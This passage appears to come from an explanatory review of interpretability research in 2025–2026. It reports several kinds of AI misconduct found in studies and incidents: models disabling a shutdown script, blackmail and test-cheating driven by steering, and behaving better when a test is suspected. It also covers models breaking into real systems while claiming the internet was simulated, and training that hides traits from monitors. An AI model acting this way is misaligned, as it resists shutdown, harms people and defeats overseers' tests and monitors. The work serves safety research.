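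The objections rule out more when interpretability is used for audits. Nanda's argument is convincing against any promise that interpretability alone will show a model to be safe. Amodei hadn't quite promised that, as Nanda acknowledged in a correction to his essay. Amodei's target for 2027, "most model problems", is less demanding, but the 2025 results gave little reason to expect even that. Auditors found planted aims, but often could have found them with less effort. Black-box methods can fail too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, which is behaviour that would make ordinary capability tests misleading.

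Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who had worked on *AxBench*, defended the field that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed them, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. He also listed practical benefits. For instance, the discovery of induction heads had led to better designs for a different kind of language model. He took this as evidence that critics were wrong to dismiss a whole field because particular methods had failed.

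Potts conceded much more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, no circuit or feature had played a part. Potts said he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected those tests to start failing as the stakes rose.

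## December 2025: Partial or complete understanding as the goal

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended complete understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao was the first author of the study that trained an autoencoder on GPT-4. The two sides disagreed about what most researchers should do next, though neither wanted the other's work to stop.

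### Starting from a problem that matters

Nanda's team was disappointed with ambitious work, including its own. For much of 2024 it had tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. The scores improved, but perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a slightly smaller error would make possible. In a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tested autoencoders on practical tasks, where simpler methods often did better.

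Self-repair also still made it hard to interpret experiments that removed components. Most tools explained one token at a time, while the behaviour that now worried safety researchers involved long written reasoning and many actions in a row. But models had become more rewarding to study, because they had begun to do things researchers had previously discussed mostly in theory, such as recognising when they were being tested.

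Under the new approach, a project starts with a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and nobody can experiment on it yet, so researchers choose a proxy task that stands in for the goal and can be measured on today's models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress a current model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic had recently done by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5.

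A badly chosen proxy task can mislead researchers. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a carelessly designed benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Researchers should therefore keep asking whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

A proxy task can also test understanding. Someone who thinks they know why a model behaved deceptively might predict the smallest prompt change that would stop the deception. The team prefers such a prediction to a feature with a plausible label, because the prediction is about the model's behaviour and can clearly fail.

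Researchers should try the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, training a probe, steering, and writing the first words of an answer (such as "My secret plan is") for the model to continue. They should use complicated methods only when these fail, even on problems they chose because they expected simple methods not to work.

Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but with a time limit. Nanda's team aims for two weeks, then looks for a task that would confirm the findings. If there isn't one, it recommends at most one more fixed period of exploration. This rule is debatable, and the announcement contains a counterexample. One project under Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on experiments without a clear goal before finding something useful. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because the group has unusually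 good judgement and early access to new models.

### Why Gemini disabled its own shutdown

In the team's main worked example, a model solves a series of maths problems at the command line, running a command to get each new one. A message warns the model that requesting the next problem will trigger a shutdown before it has finished the series. The model can disable the shutdown script, and sometimes does. Some models did this even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

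This might indicate a drive for self-preservation, or only confusion. White-box methods took a lot of resources to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers first read its written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and sometimes put the problems first. The researchers then changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority. Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

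This is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour, since a strong drive to keep running should have persisted under a clearer prompt. It is weaker evidence about a more calculating model, which might also comply once its developers had made their wishes clear, and might keep its motives out of its written reasoning. The explanation doesn't fit every model. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Nanda's team guessed that these models treat the shutdown script as a coding puzzle, but couldn't investigate because the models are closed.

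The team now thinks that both white-box and black-box methods can mislead, and that rigour comes from testing competing explanations. It previously thought white-box methods were inherently more rigorous.

### What to study with limited understanding

In a companion post, the team favoured problems that don't require a complete explanation, because they considered interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise.

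One priority is explaining apparent misalignment. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into important monitoring code. If it did so deliberately, its developer should raise the alarm and might need strong evidence to persuade others to act. If it made a mistake, an ordinary fix may be enough. A partial explanation can settle what caused one such event, but the team admits that this doesn't help with a model that seems aligned and has not yet done anything suspicious.

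The team favoured probes for monitoring because they reuse numbers the model already computes. They add so little computation that a developer could run them on every conversation and send the suspicious ones to a slower check that uses more compute.

The team thought interpretability researchers had badly neglected models that reason at length. Such a model might spend 50 sentences on a wrong approach to a maths problem, write "Wait", find its mistake and solve the problem another way. A graph of the computation behind the final token might show only that the model copied the answer from its own reasoning, when the hard part may have been noticing the mistake or choosing the new approach. Long reasoning also involves far more computation to follow. A model with 50 layers can perform about 100 steps in sequence for one token, but about 100,000 over 1,000 tokens.

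Researchers can instead treat each sentence as a unit. They let the model continue many times from just before a sentence and many times from just after it, then compare how often it reaches the right answer. If the rate rose from 30% to 80%, the sentence would clearly matter, and they could examine it with other tools.

Comparing models before and after training was another priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The base model was decent at backtracking after "Wait", but bad at judging when to backtrack. Venhoff and Arcuschin then had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer it towards backtracking. This recovered a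 substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that training had largely taught the model when to use skills it already had.

The team also wanted AI agents to take over much of the work, partly so that interpretability could keep up if AI sped up the rest of AI research.

The team gave a low ranking to toy networks and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. It also wanted a stronger justification for studying models with planted behaviours, though it valued them for specific tests such as auditing games. It saw no safety goal that lower reconstruction error would serve. The early work on circuits for repeated text, two-name sentences and modular addition would probably not have met these standards.

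The team acknowledges that much of this programme isn't mechanistic interpretability. It includes explaining behaviour without looking inside a model, as well as using a model's internals for purposes other than explanation.

### The case for understanding everything

Gao compares the two approaches to two ways of finding a software bug. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, which often takes many attempts. Or they can inspect the program as it runs with a debugger, which may reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when behaviour can't distinguish between explanations, such as when a model may be scheming.

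Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Without that knowledge, they are like someone changing settings at random until a program works again. Nanda's team, however, thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to today's.

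Gao thinks ambitious research has good measures of progress, though it can be hard to evaluate. One is the test that replaces features' activations with values predicted from their labels. Another is causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be equivalent if an explanation is right and replaces those that should be irrelevant with values from other inputs. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. Gao sees an incentive problem, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one. Nanda's team thinks ambitious work should also succeed on practical tasks.

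One commenter on Gao's post called full human understanding unattainable because a large model contains too much detail for one person, which is much the same reason Hendrycks and Hiscott give. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since something in an unexamined part of the model could make the answer wrong. The commenter asked why the work should be called ambitious if researchers settle for well-supported but incomplete answers. Gao had conceded that full understanding might be impossible. His nearer target is an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Building one might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

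### Networks with almost no connections

Gao's optimism owed much to a project that OpenAI announced on 13 November in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangling an ordinary network.

After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, and the model has little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

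The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

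One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows.

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second to the last token.
3. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

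The whole circuit has nine connections. Its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those nine, so the researchers hoped that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. Gao contrasts circuits like this one with the earlier account of the two-name sentences, which included 26 attention heads and left out the MLPs. The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it should, because the earlier researchers had to explain a model that nobody had designed to be easy to read.

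Another circuit led researchers to predict a surprising mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose it closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, so it closes two. Among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the model would close a long nested list with just one bracket. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the project's best evidence that studying circuits in sparse models can help researchers understand other models.

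Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because AI processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and waste most of their capacity on scattered ones. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

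They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about one working day. More complex tasks still involved parts with several meanings, and the circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides encouraging evidence on a narrower point, reporting that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have explanations of their own, far more than in ordinary networks.

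Gao and colleagues studied an existing model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the existing model, which became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest building a sparse counterpart for one important area of a frontier model's behaviour, such as deception. That would take less compute, but someone would first have to collect text that covers the area well.

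### Taking an ordinary network's weights apart

Gao also considered parameter decomposition promising. It splits the weights of an existing network into simpler parts, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. An early version required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced a more practical version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), but still tested it only on small models. By April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and a larger group of colleagues had decomposed a complete language model, as they describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

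Their method writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures the incoming activations along one direction, *v*, and writes the result along another, *u*. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. A separate network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rewards low estimates, but wholly or partly removing any combination of subcomponents rated 0 should not change the output.

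The word "any" matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under a weaker test, but removing either one alone would change the answer. The stricter test also rules out a useless decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a separate part for every training example. Nobody can try every combination, so an algorithm searches for the most damaging ones during training.

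The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, a little over half as many as GPT-2 small. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 matter at an average token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

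| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those rated above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Comparing the 12% with the 10% for GPT-4's autoencoder, which replaced only one layer, means little because the models are so different. The search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts is more revealing. After 20 steps, it found combinations whose removal moved the output probabilities moderately far from the original model's, with a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, which means the removals had wrecked the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some such failures may be harmless, because nobody would remove those combinations in practice. They don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations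 of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

The method does help with attention, which attribution graphs had left largely unexplained. Many subcomponents span several attention heads and have a recognisable function, such as reading from the previous token. The researchers also edited one subcomponent by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts. The change is modest, but they made it directly in the weights, where a permanent safety fix would also have to go.

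### An assistant that does the understanding

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt agreed with Nanda's team about measurable tasks but thought it paid too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones. Gao's programme took that structure seriously, but Steinhardt found it very indirect and possibly unachievable.

Steinhardt's alternative is to train an AI assistant to interpret other models. The assistant should train on a task it can do well only by learning about a model's internals, such as predicting what will happen if researchers change an activation. More data and computing power should then make the assistant better. In one such system, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, which people can inspect. A decoder then uses only this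 list to predict the model's behaviour or answer questions about it.

This could remove much of the human labour that has limited circuit analysis. But the assistant may understand the model while the people who rely on the assistant do not. It might also predict behaviour without describing the mechanism. If the list contained only "France" and "question about a capital", the decoder could predict "Paris" from general knowledge, whatever the model had computed. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a similar worry about a related kind of tool, a learned interface that may be useful without providing understanding. Steinhardt's proposal to reward assistants for claims that people can test would help if the tests cover the mechanism as well as the answer.

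### Can anyone plan a discovery?

Richard Ngo, who had defended open-ended interpretability research in 2023, objected to how Nanda's team chose its projects. He argued that planning for impact, especially within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted, before they had thought of their theories, how those theories would change the world. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. Ngo thought such work could reduce risk only with some luck and could also do harm.

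Nanda's team had anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much open-ended research the field needs, though they agreed that some people should do it. They argued that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field would probably be more useful on a practical problem. They also described the two-week limit as a time to decide whether to continue, and were happy for people to keep trying different approaches to the same hard problem.

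Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's side, because we rarely hear about the curious people who found nothing. The sparse autoencoder is a better example. Anthropic developed its version while trying to understand superposition, with no practical task in mind, and Nanda's team still values the tool for suggesting hypotheses. However, the team's experience in 2024 shows that researchers can spend a long time improving such a tool without learning what it is good for.

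### Evidence and time

Experiments could settle, or at least narrow, several of these disagreements.

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Do circuits from small or sparse models also occur in frontier models? | More predictions like the one about long lists, tested on much larger models |
| Can explanations pass strict tests and stay short enough for people to use? | Causal scrubbing on a series of larger sparse models |
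| Does detailed understanding reveal problems that simple methods miss? | Auditing games in which both kinds of team examine the same models |
| Do simple methods stop working when developers train against them? | Repeated training against a probe, with a separate check for the behaviour |

The last question matters because one of Gao's supporters expected this kind of training pressure to limit how useful pragmatic methods can become. Someone who understood the mechanism might correct the cause, and would perhaps be harder to fool. This is plausible, but the ambitious programme has not yet produced a tool for frontier models that anyone could test this way.

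Other disagreements depend on how long researchers have. Nanda's team gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five years, though it says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. The same supporter of Gao thought that ambitious research might need ten years and a lot of help from AI.

Suppose pragmatic research would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point no matter when AGI arrives. Complete understanding would reduce it by ten points, but it takes ten years and has only a 50% chance of working. Its expected reduction is five points if there is enough time, so it is the better choice only if the chance of having ten years before AGI is above 20%. Two people who agree about every experiment could therefore choose different projects because they disagree about when AGI will arrive. If AI assistance cut the ten years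 to three, some people who had chosen pragmatic research should switch.

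## 2025–2026: Features behind test awareness, personas and misconduct

Nanda's team cited the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the practical work it wanted. Anthropic needed interpretability because its behavioural tests had become hard to trust. Its *System Card* (2025) for the model, a report on pre-release testing, describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of payments it had received. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception, Fortune (2025) reported.

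From then on, researchers increasingly chose features to study in order to answer questions that came up in audits of particular models. Anthropic describes the same change in its interpretability team, which used to focus on mapping mechanisms and now applies its methods more to the behaviour of real models.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

The researchers first compared the final Sonnet 4.5 with a version from earlier in its training, using a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active on misalignment tests. Several of the largest increases were in features for fake or fictional content. On the 100 scenarios, they measured activity only on the prompt, so the increase could not come from the model's remarks about being tested.

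They then assembled 14 directions to suppress:

- Four were features from this comparison, including "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- Six were features they found less systematically, for example by checking what was active when the model mentioned a test.
- Four were differences between the activations on two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

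In each run, the researchers subtracted a multiple of one direction from the activations at every token. A small multiple had no effect and a large one produced gibberish, so they tuned the strength by hand and discarded garbled answers. Subtracting any of the directions made the model mention tests much less often. With the most effective directions, the model misbehaved in 8–9% of scenarios. With most of the others, the rate was 1–5% or stayed at zero.

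As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests less and never led to misbehaviour, so the result wasn't just the effect of disturbing the model. The control is less convincing for the four directions that came from pairs of prompts, because those directions varied in length and the random features matched only the other autoencoder features.

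The effect also depended heavily on the test.

| Test | Mentioned a test | Misbehaved | Misbehaved with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

To find out how much these features matter in ordinary use, the researchers examined 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier version of the model, which still misbehaved occasionally. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

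### What the 8% measures

The 8% may underestimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real. In one scenario, the model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a direction associated with testing. It may therefore have suspected a test without saying so, and some of that suspicion could have survived the steering in other scenarios.

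The increase in misbehaviour could also be an artefact. If a direction combined test awareness with a tendency to behave ethically, subtracting it would increase misbehaviour even in a model that was unaware of a test. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to represent ethics. But a feature for "fake or suspicious content" might also help a model notice real fraud. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing this feature mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, as expected if it had become less alert to wrongdoing. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. When the steered model deleted the files, it didn't discuss the decision, though it usually does when it misbehaves without steering.

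Even if the lower bound is right, the model was not necessarily scheming. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

The figure is also imprecise, since eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%. Choosing the most effective of 14 directions tends to exaggerate the effect too. Anthropic notes that the steered model still did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, but that difference is too small to mean much. The research-sabotage test is better evidence of real improvement, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases and the steered Sonnet 4.5 in only a few percent. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reached a similar conclusion because the model's behaviour had also improved in tests that it could not have told apart from real use.

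To choose between these readings, researchers need to know in advance how a model behaves outside tests. Hua and colleagues trained several models to behave differently during tests. If steering makes such a model behave the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, that is fair evidence that the method works, although habits trained in on purpose may be easier to suppress than natural ones.

### The same method on later models

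The problem soon affected which results Anthropic published. For Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, the company declined to give full results for its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic said the model had recognised these scenarios so often that the company didn't trust them to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

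A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had discussed the possibility that it was being tested in fewer than 10% of simulated audits. Anthropic's work on the model's internals suggested that if Opus 4.5 were much less suspicious of being tested, it would behave only slightly worse, and still much better than Opus 4.1.

In February 2026, suppressing test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than the tests indicate, or wondering about a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Steering also affected the model's unspoken awareness much less than what it wrote, so it is harder to assume that the steered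 model believes its situation is real.

Anthropic also used these features in Opus 4.6 to monitor training. One group of them was active for good reason in about one in 1,000 transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Anthropic traced this activity to particular kinds of task, such as querying an empty database or proving a false theorem. Developers can repair such tasks regardless of what the 8% meant. However, the model usually voiced its suspicion in these cases, so searching its written reasoning would probably have found many of them.

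AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview again increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. By June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour but thought the trend worth watching. As a model gets better at telling tests from real use, auditors have to rely more on steering, and unsteered tests become less able to confirm that the steering worked.

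### Personas that training brings out

Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can lead it to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's autoencoder features before and after such training. Of the features that became more active, the most important was one they called the "toxic persona", which responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models reduced them.

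Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also repaired the retrained models, so a developer who already knew about the problem could fix it without finding the feature. The feature is more useful for explaining why the effects of narrow training spread so far and for checking other models for the same change.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, automated the search for such directions. A language model uses a trait's name and description to write one set of instructions that encourages the trait and another that discourages it. The vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations when it answers under each set. The researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and making up facts in two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. Shifts along a vector during further training correlated with increases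 in the trait, and the researchers could use the vectors to flag training text likely to cause it.

Their most surprising technique was to add the unwanted vector during training. Suppose the training text rewards a trait at a strength of 1, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce the trait at a strength of 1. If researchers add the vector at that strength, the weights change little, and the trait falls back towards 0 when the vector is removed. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with a prompt instead of a vector. Anthropic describes a model that was trained on examples of cheating in programming tests, with prompts that asked it to cheat, and did not learn to cheat. Prompting is much simpler, so steering during training is only worthwhile if it works better than a well-chosen prompt.

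Penalising a model whenever a bad feature is active would be more dangerous. As in Hubinger's example of the gold coins, training might only hide the trait. Let *v* be the direction that a monitor reads and *u* another direction at right angles to it. Suppose the behaviour depends on both:

strength of the behaviour = 0.8 × (activity along *v*) + 0.6 × (activity along *u*)

At first the activity is 0.8 along *v* and 0.6 along *u*, so the strength is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Training against the monitor could change the activity to 0 along *v* and 1.67 along *u*. The monitor would then read zero, but the strength would still be 1. Adding the vector during training avoids rewarding the model for a low reading, though it won't prevent any part of the trait that the vector doesn't capture.

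The same caution applies when a persona feature suggests that a model is better aligned. In Sonnet 4.5, a feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters had become less active by the end of training, and so had one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model really was better aligned. The inference is reasonable if nobody trained the model to suppress those features.

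### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Anthropic's researchers also noticed that Claude could seem frustrated or desperate, and wanted to know whether this affected its behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions in Sonnet 4.5. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

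For each emotion, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, without naming the emotion. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then calculated

vector for "desperate" = average over the desperate stories − average over all the emotions

and removed the main patterns that also occur in emotionally neutral text.

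They checked that the vectors responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, and the vectors' activity changed when only the dose was changed from safe to dangerous. In another, the model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and they ranked the activities by Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, enough for the model to choose it about 77% of the time over one that had started with the same score. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points.

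The tests of misconduct used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The final Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail here because it was too aware of being tested, so Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version. They steered at a strength of 5% of the typical activation size.

| Change | Blackmail |
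|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Desperation had a similar effect on cheating in seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% when they strongly amplified it. In one amplified run, the model's written reasoning stayed calm while it devised the cheat, so someone who read only the text would have missed the apparent cause.

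These effects are large in both directions and on two quite different tasks. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects don't simply depend on good or bad mood. A lower blackmail rate could also coincide with worse behaviour. With strong anger, the model gave up its leverage by telling the whole company about the affair. More "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but increased sycophancy.

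According to a summary by hugobowne, in *Section 4b*, Anthropic found that steering a later model, Mythos Preview, with "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while frustration and paranoia vectors had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared before destructive actions in unsteered transcripts. Sofroniew and colleagues had suggested monitoring deployed models for extreme desperation or anger, which Luo Lab at Stanford likened to psychiatric monitoring. Such a monitor could miss destructive actions linked to relaxation, and it would need new tests for each model and each kind of misconduct.

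Sofroniew and colleagues also warn against simply training a model to show less negative emotion, because it might learn to conceal the emotion instead and could then start concealing other things.

### Evidence from real break-ins

In 2026, researchers gained examples of misconduct that nobody had staged. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The company first regarded these mainly as operational failures, because the models had generally written that their targets were part of the exercise. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth incident and conceded that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

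The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it some. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model kept writing that the internet was simulated.

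Much of the evidence against that explanation came from the model's behaviour. When investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1% in the original reasoning. The investigators also edited the transcript at the point just before the model committed to the upload. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

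Investigators then examined the activations with a natural language autoencoder, which describes them in sentences, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

- In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real.
- The template lens detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.
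- When the model told investigators that its actions were harmless, the autoencoder gave consistent signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers.

Anthropic calls this weak evidence. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain fabrications, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" may only restate what the model was openly writing. The 44 actions would be stronger evidence if the tool rarely described the environment as real when a model was actually in a simulation. Like probes, these tools can't show that a hidden doubt affected what the model did.

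A second model, an internal one that broke into several companies' systems, provided a slightly better comparison, though still with very few cases. In 210 answers, the model said it would stop if the target were real but continued anyway, and investigators found consistent signs of rationalisation in ten of these. They found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

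The activations therefore added a reason to doubt that the models were sincere, though the reruns had already shown that Mythos 5's conduct didn't depend much on its stated belief. That doubt could matter for monitoring, because a new Anthropic monitor that reads written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack in a test after accepting the model's argument about a simulation. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents as a whole.

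### How well each target held up

| Target | Test by intervention | Link to unsteered behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Test awareness | Suppression, with random features as a control | Weak |
| Personas | Adding and subtracting in GPT-4o and two small models | Tracks traits that training introduces |
| Emotion concepts | Steering in both directions on several tasks | "Desperate" more active on prompts that led to more blackmail |
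| Hidden doubts in the incidents | None of the readings above | Suggestive, with an innocent explanation |

Emotion concepts have the strongest causal evidence of the four, and test awareness has probably changed audits the most. Chen and colleagues tested persona vectors on small models, but the other studies used models at or near the frontier. None of the work required researchers to know the circuit, only a direction and a way to measure behaviour. Other researchers have begun to look for the underlying mechanisms. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2026), for example, searches for the components that produce emotional expression, using input texts without emotion words.

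The missing circuit matters most when auditors have to decide what a model was doing. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how test awareness reduces misconduct in Sonnet 4.5, and suggests tracing the circuit to find out. A smaller case from Opus 4.6 shows how tracing can help explain a model's behavior. The model called a tool that returned 492, but told the user that the result was 491. An attribution graph traced the error to an answer the model had worked out before it called the tool, which had outcompeted the tool's result. Features for deception were also active in the transcript, which might suggest a deliberate lie, but they became active only after the model had given the wrong number, so they could not have caused it. They seem to have detected that the answer was misleading, though the model did not correct it.

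## 2026: Reading unspoken reasoning in words

In the break-in cases, Anthropic's investigators examined the models' activations because the models' written reasoning had misled them. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had described reading a model's written reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. A year later, models were leaving much more of their reasoning unwritten.

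### What models no longer write down

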